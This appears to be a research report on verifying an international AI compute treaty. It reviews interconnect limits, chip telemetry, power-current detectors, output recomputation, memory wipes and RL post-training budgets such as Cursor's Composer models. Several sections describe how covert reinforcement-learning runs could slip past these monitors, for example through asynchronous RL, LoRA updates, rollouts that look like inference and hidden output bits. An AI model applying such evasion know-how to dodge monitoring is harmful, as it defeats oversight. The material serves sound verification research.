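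### A small test of an interconnect limit

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also built a working version. They recorded the traffic between two servers, each with two A100s (an older Nvidia data-centre chip). For training, they took two existing models, the larger with 8 billion parameters, and trained them further on web text. For inference, they had other models write text and generate images and short videos.

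| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 0.7 MB per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kB per second |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB per second. Standard training exceeded it by a factor of at least 2,000. The low-communication run used DiLoCo, a published method for training across distant sites. It sent about a hundredth as much data in total as the standard run, but its bursts still exceeded the limit. They tested only one such method in one configuration, and they accept that better methods of distributed training might stay below the limit.

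Both training runs began with existing models, so MIRI's draft treaty would class them as post-training. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that inspectors could recognise one form of post-training, in which a state trains all of a model's weights on more text and spreads the work over several groups of chips.

However, the test was very small, using models that fitted on one or two chips, while production systems run one model on dozens. The image service came close to the limit while producing only one picture every two seconds, so a busy commercial service would probably need a higher limit. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so the rules would need an exception for loading. The monitor was ordinary software on machines that the monitored party controls, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable".

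Their most important caveat for covert post-training is that the method relies on a gap between training and inference, which they expect mainly when a developer pre-trains all of a model's weights. RL combines a large amount of inference with a small amount of conventional training, and LoRA changes so few weights that there is less data to send. They say the method may not work against either and leave both for later research.

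### Recognising training from readings on the chip

Inspectors could also look at each chip separately. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish training from everything else a chip might be doing. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is, and took each one once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip.

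The classifier relies on how the readings change over time, because a single snapshot would not have been enough to tell training from inference. In a separate comparison of 286 inference set-ups, 35% had the same ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training does.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time overall. Rahman and Tajdari also repeatedly left one family of disguised runs out of its training data and then tested it on that family. Average accuracy on these unseen families was 92.2%. Two of the families came from evaders who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. It recognised 87% of the training in one and 43% in the other, the lowest rate for any family. It recognised at least 99.6% of disguised runs on several chips at once. This result matters more for a treaty than the single-chip results, since a large model needs many chips.

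The classifier misclassified about 3.1% of the 30-second readings from permitted work as training. At that rate, a chip that never trained anything would set off about 88 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine many readings before acting. The results also assume that nobody can falsify the readings, which would require secure hardware that the chips do not yet have. No run used more than eight chips.

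The test set had 867 training runs, of which 446 were undisguised and 421 were disguised. Rahman and Tajdari divide the undisguised runs into supervised training on one chip, two ways of spreading training over several chips, and LoRA fine-tuning. They do not list RL in either group. The 98.2% figure is therefore good evidence about pre-training and supervised fine-tuning on a single server, but almost no evidence about whether the classifier would recognise an RL run.

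### Measuring the current from outside

An inspector who clamps a probe around a chip's power cable does not have to trust readings from the operator's machines. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings this way on one H200, using 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

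Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, describes a detector that learns from recordings of the operator's declared work, rather than from examples of training, and raises an alarm at anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds.

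Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. The model ran on a single chip and had 168 million parameters; Kimi K2 has about 6,000 times as many. Recordings of permitted work also go out of date. When Kimpson recorded the work on a single day, the detector flagged 29% of the same work on other days. If the recordings are incomplete or unreliable, the detector can fail, sometimes without warning.

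An alarm from this detector means only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector reacts to scientific computing as strongly as to training, so an alarm would give inspectors a reason to ask questions but would not prove a violation.

### Why reinforcement learning looks like inference

In RL, generating rollouts takes longer than training on them. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that generation took 65% to 72% of the time in each training step. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long answers, over 90%. *History Rhymes* (2025) found a share above 95% when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or more.

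Reinforcement learning and inference often use the same software too. According to *Jet-RL* (2026), developers typically generate rollouts with inference engines such as vLLM, which also runs public chatbots. Sarbakysh and Moskvin used text generation with vLLM to represent permitted inference in their experiment.

The most detailed measurements come from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, call its rollout generator "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". For the larger reasoning model, the generator used 87% of the energy in the preference-training and RL stages. Its chips drew about 600 watts each, while those that updated the weights drew 130 to 220 watts because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for rollouts.

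In the Olmo run, the chips that did the training drew the least power, and the busiest chips did no training. This undermines one argument for telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari reason that training is hard to hide because it takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and therefore more energy, which holds for a chip that trains continuously. Kimpson's detector has a related weakness, because if an operator has declared that its chips serve users, rollouts may look just like that declared use.

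RL produces some traffic that inference doesn't, because the generators need new weights. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, which had 512 rollouts per step and averaged about 69 seconds per step, gives an idea of how much. Suppose a similar run had its trainers in one group of chips and its generators in others, rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, and every step ended with a transfer of weights.

| What crosses between groups | Bytes per second, on average |
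|---|---|
| Gradients in pre-training (Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate) | 10¹¹ |
| New weights for one copy of the model in RL | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| The same, if LoRA cuts the data to 1% | 2 × 10⁸ |
| Text in ordinary inference (their estimate) | 10⁶ |
| Finished rollouts in RL | 1.5 × 10⁵ |

The rollouts would pass as inference, but the weight transfers would not. At 1 MB per second, sending one full set of weights would take over two weeks. Even the LoRA version would take nearly four hours, or more than four years over R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. An interconnect limit might therefore constrain large RL runs more than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's caveat suggests, as long as the run has to span more than one group. If the trainers and generators fit inside one group, the limit has no effect. In the earlier example, 128 H100s in one group could reach MIRI's post-training cap in 18 days at 50% utilisation.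 RL would take several times longer, but a state might well accept the delay.

The exception for loading models could also let RL weight updates through, because an RL trainer sends its new weights in one direction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading also sends data in one direction, whereas training sends it both ways. A workable exception would have to limit how often an operator can load a model or, as they suggest, have inspectors approve the weights first.

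### Weight updates

Every RL step ends with an ordinary training update on some of the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp found that a chip's current dips briefly while it changes the weights, and that this dip was the clearest sign of training in their recordings. For the disguised runs that were hardest to detect, their detection rate had been between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. It rose to at least 98% when they added a rule that looks for the dip.

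This is the best evidence that inspectors could recognise an RL trainer, but it is indirect. The recordings covered only supervised training and inference that processed prompts without generating answers. An RL run spends most of its time generating, which loads a chip differently from processing prompts. Gargiulo and Kulp also set the rule so that it caused no false alarms on their own recordings, which makes it look somewhat more accurate than it would be in use.

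Detecting an update does not quite prove that a model has changed, either. Kimpson included runs that performed the steps of training but discarded every update, and the detector flagged those too.

Inspectors would also need to be watching the right chips. Suppose an RL run uses 64 chips, of which 8 train and 56 generate, and inspectors have probes on a random tenth of all the chips in the data centre. Their chance of covering at least one trainer is

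$$1 - 0.9^{8} \approx 57\%.$$

If all 64 chips were training, as in pre-training, the chance that at least one of them had a probe would be 99.9%. Putting probes on every chip would solve the problem but cost much more. The problem also shrinks if the operator runs both stages on the same chips, because every chip then takes part in the updates. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) compares this layout with one other.

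*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how to save electricity, reports the power draw of 32 H100s separately for the generation and training phases of RL. Researchers could probably use similar recordings to test directly whether a detector can pick out the training phase.

### Periodic synchronisation

Pre-training also makes a facility's power draw rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating together and exchanging gradients. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm that needs only a meter on the facility's power supply, read twice a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight disguises tested, one often defeated the detector over five minutes, but a full day of monitoring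 still caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. All of these results come from simulation, and other loads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

RL can also produce a repeating pattern of chip activity. In synchronous RL, as *RollPacker* (2025) explains, every rollout in a batch must finish before training starts, and the weights change only when training ends. *History Rhymes* reports a step in which the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76% of the generation phase. A commercial service would normally give that chip another customer's request, so many chips falling idle one after another and then restarting together could be a useful sign of RL.

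The detector that Kimpson and colleagues built would probably miss this pattern, because it searches for cycles of about half a second to three seconds. A step of R1-Zero took 69 seconds, so a five-minute recording would contain only four. A day would contain more than 1,200, which might be enough for a detector designed for slow cycles, but nobody seems to have tested one on RL.

Developers also have a good reason to abandon synchronous reinforcement learning. *MCP-Universe RL* reports that training was about twice as fast when generation and updates ran at the same time on separate chips. The Olmo 3 team also trained this way and, like Mistral, sent new weights to the generators while they were still producing text. This removes most of the generators' waiting, and with it much of the rhythm in their activity. A state that copied current practice simply to save time would therefore be harder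 to detect.

### Undeclared weights

After the first weight update, the generators run an undeclared model. Unlike the rhythm, this sign doesn't depend on how the developer arranges the work, because an RL run has to change the weights to achieve anything.

Network traffic and chip telemetry are poorly suited to detecting a covertly updated model. The updated model has the same number of weights as the declared one, does the same arithmetic for each token and sends out the same amount of text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that an interconnect limit cannot distinguish one model's inference from another's. The telemetry and current studies did not test whether two versions of a model leave different traces, and there is little reason to expect a clear difference when only the values of the weights have changed. To find out which weights produced an answer, inspectors would have to examine its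 content, for instance by running the declared model on the same prompt and comparing the results.

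## Checking inference by recomputing outputs and accounting for memory and compute

Comparing a machine's answers with the declared model's requires more from the operator (the company or state that runs the machines) than measuring traffic or power does. The operator has to declare its models, keep records and let someone repeat its work.

### Rerunning a sample of the outputs

The operator first declares the weights, software, number format and token-selection settings that its machines use. It can commit to the weights without handing them over by giving inspectors a hash, a short string computed from the weights file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. If the declared model is open-weight, such as Kimi K2, inspectors can download it and compute the hash themselves. Baker and colleagues would also require a declared training history for any model in large-scale use.

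Devices at the edge of the data centre record what goes in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that hashes all this traffic and sends inspectors only the hashes, while the operator stores the traffic. The operator can't rewrite its records afterwards, and the inspectors don't see customers' messages. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, because splitters in the optical cables let each side check what the other's equipment sends.

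Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator must produce the matching prompts and answers, and a separate, isolated cluster reruns them. Shavit proposed such a cluster in 2023 for repeating segments of a declared training run. Repeating inference is faster than running it the first time, because the answer already exists and the model can process all of it in one pass instead of generating a token at a time. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that it is often three to five times as fast.

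The last step is to compare the tokens. RL changes the model's weights, so its rollouts should fail the comparison once the weights have changed enough. But inspectors can compare only what passes through the recording devices. If those devices surround a whole data centre, they don't record what its machines send each other. Cankaya and colleagues say that their gateway directly prevents the export of results from undeclared work, but not the work itself. Recording each rack's traffic separately would reveal more but require many more devices.

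### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a chip kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 would come to 1,000 when added from left to right, because rounding removes each 4 in turn. Adding the two 4s first would give 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

The order in which a chip adds numbers affects how the results are rounded, and that order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, after which the answers diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking its most probable token, and gave 80 different answers.

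Chatbots also choose tokens partly at random on purpose. The main method in *DiFR* deals with this by having the operator and the inspectors use the same seed, a number from which both generate identical "random" values. Each candidate token i gets the score

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

where ℓ_i is the model's own score for the token, g_i is the random value and T, the temperature, sets how much the randomness matters. The model outputs the token with the highest z. If the operator reports token t and the rerun prefers token s, the discrepancy is

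$$\delta = z_s - z_t.$$

Suppose the rerun gives "fix" a score of 2.40, "repair" 2.39 and "replace" 1.10. The discrepancy is zero if the operator reported "fix", 0.01 if they reported "repair" and 1.30 if they reported "replace". Rounding could explain a discrepancy of 0.01, but almost certainly not one of 1.30. Inspectors average the discrepancies over many tokens before reaching a conclusion.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters on A100s and H200s. With an honest operator, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each, the method could distinguish altered from honest output almost perfectly with as few as 300 tokens. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On the largest model, the method could not reliably detect a small rise in sampling temperature when the honest outputs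 came from a mixture of chips, but it could when the inspectors' chips matched the operator's.

None of these alterations was further training, but compression is a reasonable stand-in because it changes nearly every weight slightly. A run like R1-Zero's, which raised a competition score fivefold, would almost certainly change the model's answers to mathematics problems. On unrelated prompts, a lightly trained model might produce nearly the same tokens as its base, so inspectors would need to check many more tokens to detect the training. Researchers could test this with little compute on any open model published both before and after reinforcement learning.

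The other approach is to remove the rounding differences. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that uses one type of chip per request, fixes the software versions and seeds, and performs its additions in an order that doesn't depend on how many requests share the chip, so a rerun can match the original output exactly. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has released such software for a large production model, supposedly with little loss of speed. Thinking Machines Lab, another AI developer, reportedly puts its own loss at about 5%.

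Requiring a rerun to match the original output exactly is worth some loss of speed, because undeclared data can be hidden within any tolerance. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (2026) uses a test that accepts a rerun if its distance from the original is below a threshold fixed in advance. As the title suggests, checking more outputs does not make up for a loose threshold.

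In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) measured how much hidden information an answer could carry before their check rejected it. For a model with 30 billion parameters, they cut that amount to below 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. (They give the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.) Cankaya and colleagues convert the result to about 0.1 bits per token and calculate that 200,000 busy chips could still send out 40 million hidden bits per second.

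### How many outputs to check

Suppose that an operator's machines produce a billion answers in a month, and that a million of them are really RL rollouts from an undeclared model. The undeclared share p is 0.1%. If inspectors check n answers at random, and a rerun always recognises a rollout, their chance of finding at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Answers checked | Chance of detection if p = 0.1% | Chance of detection if p = 1% |
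|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |
| 3,200 | 96% | more than 99.9% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of answers, so 3,200 checks would work as well for a trillion answers as for a billion, provided the undeclared share stayed the same. The checks also take little compute. If each answer has 10,000 tokens and the model has 32 billion active parameters, rerunning 3,200 answers takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly one H100-hour at 50% utilisation.

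False alarms are the harder problem. If 1% of honest answers failed the comparison, the 3,200 checks would produce about 32 false alarms and 3 real detections, and inspectors couldn't tell from the total that anything was wrong. If only 0.01% failed, inspectors would expect about one false alarm in every three samples of that size, so they could investigate every alarm. A long rollout helps because 10,000 tokens are more than Karvonen and colleagues usually needed to recognise even a subtle change.

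### Accounting for the rest of the machine

Even if the rerun answers match the recorded ones perfectly, the chips may also have been doing other work. Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes additional checks that address this.

For both proof of work and proof of memory, inspectors measure how much computing or memory the rerun requests needed, scale that up to all the declared requests, and compare the total with what the machines could have supplied. If the declared work accounts for 97% of the capacity, at most 3% was free for anything else, give or take the error in the estimates. Proof of work limits how much undeclared computing could have taken place, while proof of memory limits the space for an undeclared model and for the extra data that training has to store.

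Memory is probably easier to account for than compute. A chip generating text often leaves more than half of its arithmetic capacity idle while it waits for data from memory. An honest operator would then fail a strict proof of work unless its chips filled the idle time with pointless calculations, which would use electricity and could slow the service.

A memory wipe removes whatever the operator hasn't declared. The chips fill their memory with random-looking data generated from a seed that the inspectors know. The inspectors then ask for randomly chosen pieces of the data. The data takes time to generate, so a chip can answer quickly only if it has stored those pieces. Once the fill is complete, the operator reloads the declared model from an approved list. The data has to fill very nearly all of the memory. By Clymer's figures, a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each holds 19,200 GB, so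 a 1 GB model would fit into 0.005% of it.

### How strong the checks would have to be

Clymer concludes that bandwidth limits alone might hardly slow training, above all if the training is RL. This is less hopeful than the previous section's estimate of the delays at 1 MB per second. Clymer considers a limit ten times stricter, 100 kB per second for each rack, and still expects developers to find ways of working within it. To be confident of a substantial slowdown with today's algorithms, Clymer would want at least one of three measures:

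| Measure | What it rules out | Strength required | Securely feasible with a year's notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work or memory | Large undeclared workloads beside the declared one | Accounts for over 95% of computation | Probably, with many snags |
| Memory wipes | Undeclared weights left from before the wipe | Every few minutes | Perhaps impractical |
| Output recomputation | Answers from an undeclared model | Hidden capacity below 0.01% | Probably, but perhaps not even below 1% |

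The 95% figure comes from Clymer's assumption that a state could keep about 5% of its chips at undeclared sites, which none of these checks reach, so a similar amount of spare capacity at declared sites would not add much. Wipes must be frequent enough to erase new weights before anyone can finish loading them. At 100 kB per second, loading even 3 GB takes more than eight hours. The limit on hidden output is strict because RL can learn from a small selection of its rollouts. Performance starts to suffer when a developer keeps only one rollout in 16, and Clymer knows of no published method that works with one in 10,000.

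Clymer originally called it an open question whether anyone could introduce such measures quickly. But a later note says that developing them at short notice is feasible, that proof of memory and output recomputation are "probably workable", and that some prototypes should appear within months.

These thresholds are meant to slow a country's most advanced training, and the accounting threshold is much too loose to catch a single covert post-training run. At 10% utilisation, an RL run at MIRI's cap takes up only about 0.4% of a month's chip-hours in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, so a dozen such runs would fit in the unexplained 5%. To rule out even one, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the chip-hours.

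Wipes and recomputation hold up better against small runs. A wipe erases undeclared weights however little training went into them. The chance that recomputation detects a run depends on the share of recorded answers that come from the undeclared model. If that share were 0.4%, about 750 checks would have a 95% chance of detecting the run. For covert post-training at a declared site, recomputation therefore looks like the more useful of the two measures endorsed in Clymer's note, if the recording devices are close enough to the chips for the rollouts to pass through them.

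### What engineers have built so far

Software for comparing outputs is the most advanced part. Karvonen and colleagues have released software that works with the standard version of vLLM and adds no overhead for the operator, who only has to use seeds that the inspectors know. But the largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K2's trillion, and they did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Rinberg and colleagues limited hidden output to 0.5%, which is about 50 times looser than Clymer requires, although the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing.

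The recording gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 million bits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They point out that existing traffic filters of a similar kind reach the higher speed, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

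Memory wipes fall much further short of what Clymer asks for. In an early test, the engineering company Amodo Design reportedly took about 24 hours to wipe a rack and still left more than 100 TB unwiped, mostly on solid-state drives. Keeping the drives outside the rack might bring the time down to about 43 minutes. A daily wipe would then take up 3% of the rack's working time, which an operator might accept, but a wipe that long can't be repeated every few minutes.

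Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, would combine several of these checks. It would remove the fast network between racks, cap traffic on the slower one, wipe memory and recompute a sample of the racks' outputs. Recomputing proves that the declared program ran but doesn't prove that it is harmless, so the plan also relies on a list of approved weights and inference code. That suits a treaty that permits particular old models, since those models would make up the list. Engineers who design such systems for rival states hope to keep the cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but nobody has yet run the whole system in a working data centre.

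Protecting the operator's secrets may be harder than the engineering. The cluster that reruns the work has to process the operator's weights, code and customers' messages, so the operator has reason to fear leaks if the inspectors supply the cluster. Scher and Thiergart note that the cluster could in principle report only whether the declaration was correct. They also warn that in some futures the information it processes would be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. The problem is smaller when the declared model is open-weight, because its weights are already public, but the prompts could still reveal what a government is working on.

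Cryptography could remove the need for a shared cluster. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights. These proofs are slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about half an hour for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Checking only a sample of outputs would make this more practical, since 3,200 such proofs would take about 1,600 chip-hours, but larger models would need more compute. Chips could instead attach a signed certificate to each output, identifying the weights that produced it. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no vendor sells this and that it still needs research. Both sides would again have to trust the chips.

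*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers proofs that take milliseconds. They guarantee only that the operator did not use a model that behaves substantially differently from the declared one, and a short post-training run might not change a model's behaviour enough to be detected.

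## Whether growing reinforcement learning budgets restore detectability

Most of the checks described so far work better on large runs than on small ones. Inspectors could therefore detect violations more easily if useful post-training required a lot of compute, and developers have been using much more compute for it since 2024.

Larger post-training budgets may make serious violations easier to detect. If a developer now has to spend as much on post-training as on pre-training to compete, a state that secretly spends a hundredth of that will get a model well behind the best, and its violation will matter little. A state that spends enough to matter will need thousands of chips for months, the kind of operation Baker and colleagues set out to detect. This argument assumes that post-training has become this expensive and that a dangerous violation would have to cost as much as a competitive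 product.

### RL's share of training compute

Developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on RL, though DeepSeek is an exception. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put the RL for R1-Zero at 3.75% of the compute used to pre-train its base model. They start from 100,000 chip-hours of RL, which implies about 2.7 million for pre-training, so the 3.75% is probably a share of chip-hours. The share of FLOP would be lower, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does.

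OpenAI has disclosed only the relative growth in RL compute across its o-series of reasoning models. It used about ten times as much for o3, in 2025, as for o1, in 2024. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, illustrates this with RL adding 1% to pre-training compute for o1 and 10% for o3. Those percentages are his guesses, since OpenAI removed the absolute numbers from its charts. In July 2025, the AI company xAI showed a chart in its Grok 4 launch video suggesting that the model's RL compute had reached the level of its pre-training compute. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

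The highest ratios come from Cursor, which stated them for two programming models in 2026.

| Model | Year | Post-training compute as a share of pre-training | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2024 | About 1% | Ord's illustration |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | 3.75% | DeepSeek's chip-hours |
| o3 | 2025 | About 10% | Ord's illustration |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 100% | xAI's chart, as Ord reads it |
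| Composer 2 | 2026 | About 300% | A Cursor executive |
| Composer 2.5 | 2026 | About 570% | Cursor's product page |

The rise is real, but the rows aren't fully comparable. Cursor's figures include continued pre-training as well as RL. They are also relative to another developer's base model, which took perhaps a third of the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP that Ord gives for pre-training leading models of o3's generation. The same amount of RL would be a smaller share of a larger pre-training run.

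It isn't clear that RL's share of training compute will keep growing. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how best to divide a fixed compute budget between training stages. They used chess because small chess models take little enough compute to train many times. They pre-trained each model on human games, fine-tuned it on lines of play and then used RL on puzzles with known solutions. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. But Kimi K2's pre-training used about 46,000 times as much compute as their largest pre-training runs. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that the best share for RL first rises with the budget and then falls.

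Both analyses assume that the developer pays for pre-training. A state that downloads its base model avoids that expense, so all its own spending will go into further training, regardless of how the leading companies divide theirs between the two.

### Composer 2 and Composer 2.5

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that it was built on another company's model. Users found references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight successor to Kimi K2, and Cursor then confirmed that it had used the model. Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a statement in which Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor on its "continued pretraining & high-compute RL training" and said that Cursor had a commercial agreement to use the model.

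Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about "1/4 of the compute spent on the final model came from the base", according to Dataconomy. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) gives the same account, but The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) calls it a quarter of the pre-training. Synopticon Research quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger describing a "4× scale-up" and notes that the 4× may or may not include the base. If it does, the base is a quarter of the total, which matches Robinson's figure. Robinson referred to all the compute spent on the final model, so the most natural reading is that the base accounted for about a quarter of total compute, not just of pre-training.

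Cursor states on its product page that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, released in May, "goes into additional training and RL". That leaves 15% for the base, which was the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2.

If the base accounts for a share s of the total, the added compute is

$$C_{\text{added}} = C_{\text{base}} \times \frac{1-s}{s}.$$

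Kimi K2's pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Kimi K2.5 took at least that much. With s at a quarter, Cursor added about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 90 times the cap on post-training in MIRI's draft treaty and nine times the level at which the draft forbids pre-training a new model. For Composer 2.5, with s at 15%, Cursor added 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 170 times the cap.

These estimates could be off by a factor of two or more in either direction. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* attributes 7.5% in Cursor's chart to Kimi K2 and another 7.5% to Kimi K2.5. If those two stages used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, Composer 2.5's added training doubles to 340 times the cap. Cursor also doesn't specify whether its shares are of FLOP, chip-hours or money. If they are of chip-hours, and the base training ran at 25% utilisation but the added training at 10%, the figure for Composer 2 falls to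 about 36 times the cap. Under every reading, Cursor's training would grossly violate a treaty like MIRI's.

The next table shows what the compute bought. The scores are percentages, and Cursor ran the Kimi tests with its own software.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench-3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | – |
| CursorBench 3.1, with harder tasks | – | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
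| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

On CursorBench-3, Composer 2 scored close to GPT-5.4 (63.9) and above Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2), two of the best closed models at the time. Cursor built that benchmark from its own engineers' work and trained the model with the same software, so the 25-point gain probably overstates the general improvement. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would leave Composer 2 with almost no gain there. But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on a coding index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, so the improvement isn't confined to Cursor's tests.

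This is good evidence for the hopeful argument's first claim. Cursor started from a strong open model and was catching up with the leaders in a single field, yet it still chose to use three times the base model's compute. This doesn't show that Cursor needed that much, because the company hasn't published how well a much shorter run would have done.

### How visible such a run would be

At 10% utilisation, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 25 million H100-hours, nearly nine times the smallest operation within Baker and colleagues' scope. The run's visibility would depend on how quickly the state wanted its model.

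| Length of the run | H100s | Power | Share of a site with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 35,000 | 35 MW | 35% |
| 3 months | 11,600 | 12 MW | 12% |
| 1 year | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | 2.9% |

To finish quickly, a state would need either a site large enough to be recognised fairly reliably in satellite images, or so much of a declared data centre that inspectors would almost certainly notice the gap in its accounts. If it trained more slowly, it would stay below 10 MW and within the 5% of capacity that Joshua Clymer's accounting checks leave unexplained. Even the three-month run would draw only about 2.3 MW at 50% utilisation. Inspectors would therefore again have a chance of detecting covert post-training if it used as much compute as Composer, but it would not be conspicuous.

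The compute need not be in one place either. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the training job used chips in three regions, and a partner company, Fireworks AI, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. The weight updates sent between these sites were much smaller than a full copy of the model, so an interconnect limit would slow such a run less than the earlier estimates suggest. An inspectorate would have to add up compute from several owners and countries to measure the run's size.

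Although nobody was inspecting Cursor, outsiders found the base model by noticing references to it. They learned the size of the training from Cursor itself.

### What more RL buys

A state would have to spend this much only if a smaller run gave it a much worse model. Ord's paper is about returns to RL, not treaties, but it is directly relevant to how much worse the model would be.

When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, one plotted against the compute spent on RL and the other against the compute the finished model used per answer. A hundredfold increase in compute per answer raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In both charts, each tenfold increase in compute adds nearly the same number of percentage points, so going from 20% to 80% through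 RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 agrees fairly well, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute.

As a rule of thumb, multiplying RL compute by k gives about the same gain as multiplying the inference compute per answer by √k, so a 100-fold increase in RL compute roughly matches a tenfold increase in inference compute.

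Developers could accept such returns while RL used a small part of total training compute. Ord points out that once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. He estimates that an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more RL compute, which no company could provide.

Cursor's earlier models also fit this picture. Cursor says that it scaled RL by more than 20 times between Composer 1 and Composer 1.5. The score on CursorBench rose from 38.0 to 44.2, and the score on Terminal-Bench from 40.0 to 47.9. (Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that Composer 1.5's RL already took more compute than pre-training its base.)

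Poor returns to reinforcement learning help inspectors if a state wants to go far beyond existing models, because it would then need an enormous run. A state content to fall somewhat short benefits from them instead, because it loses relatively little performance by training with much less compute. A run at MIRI's cap has about a ninetieth of the compute that Cursor added for Composer 2. By Ord's rule, the state could make up the difference by using about nine or ten times as much compute on each answer, which a limit on training compute would not prevent. The extra inference would be expensive for a company with millions of customers, but much less so for a government with a few important tasks.

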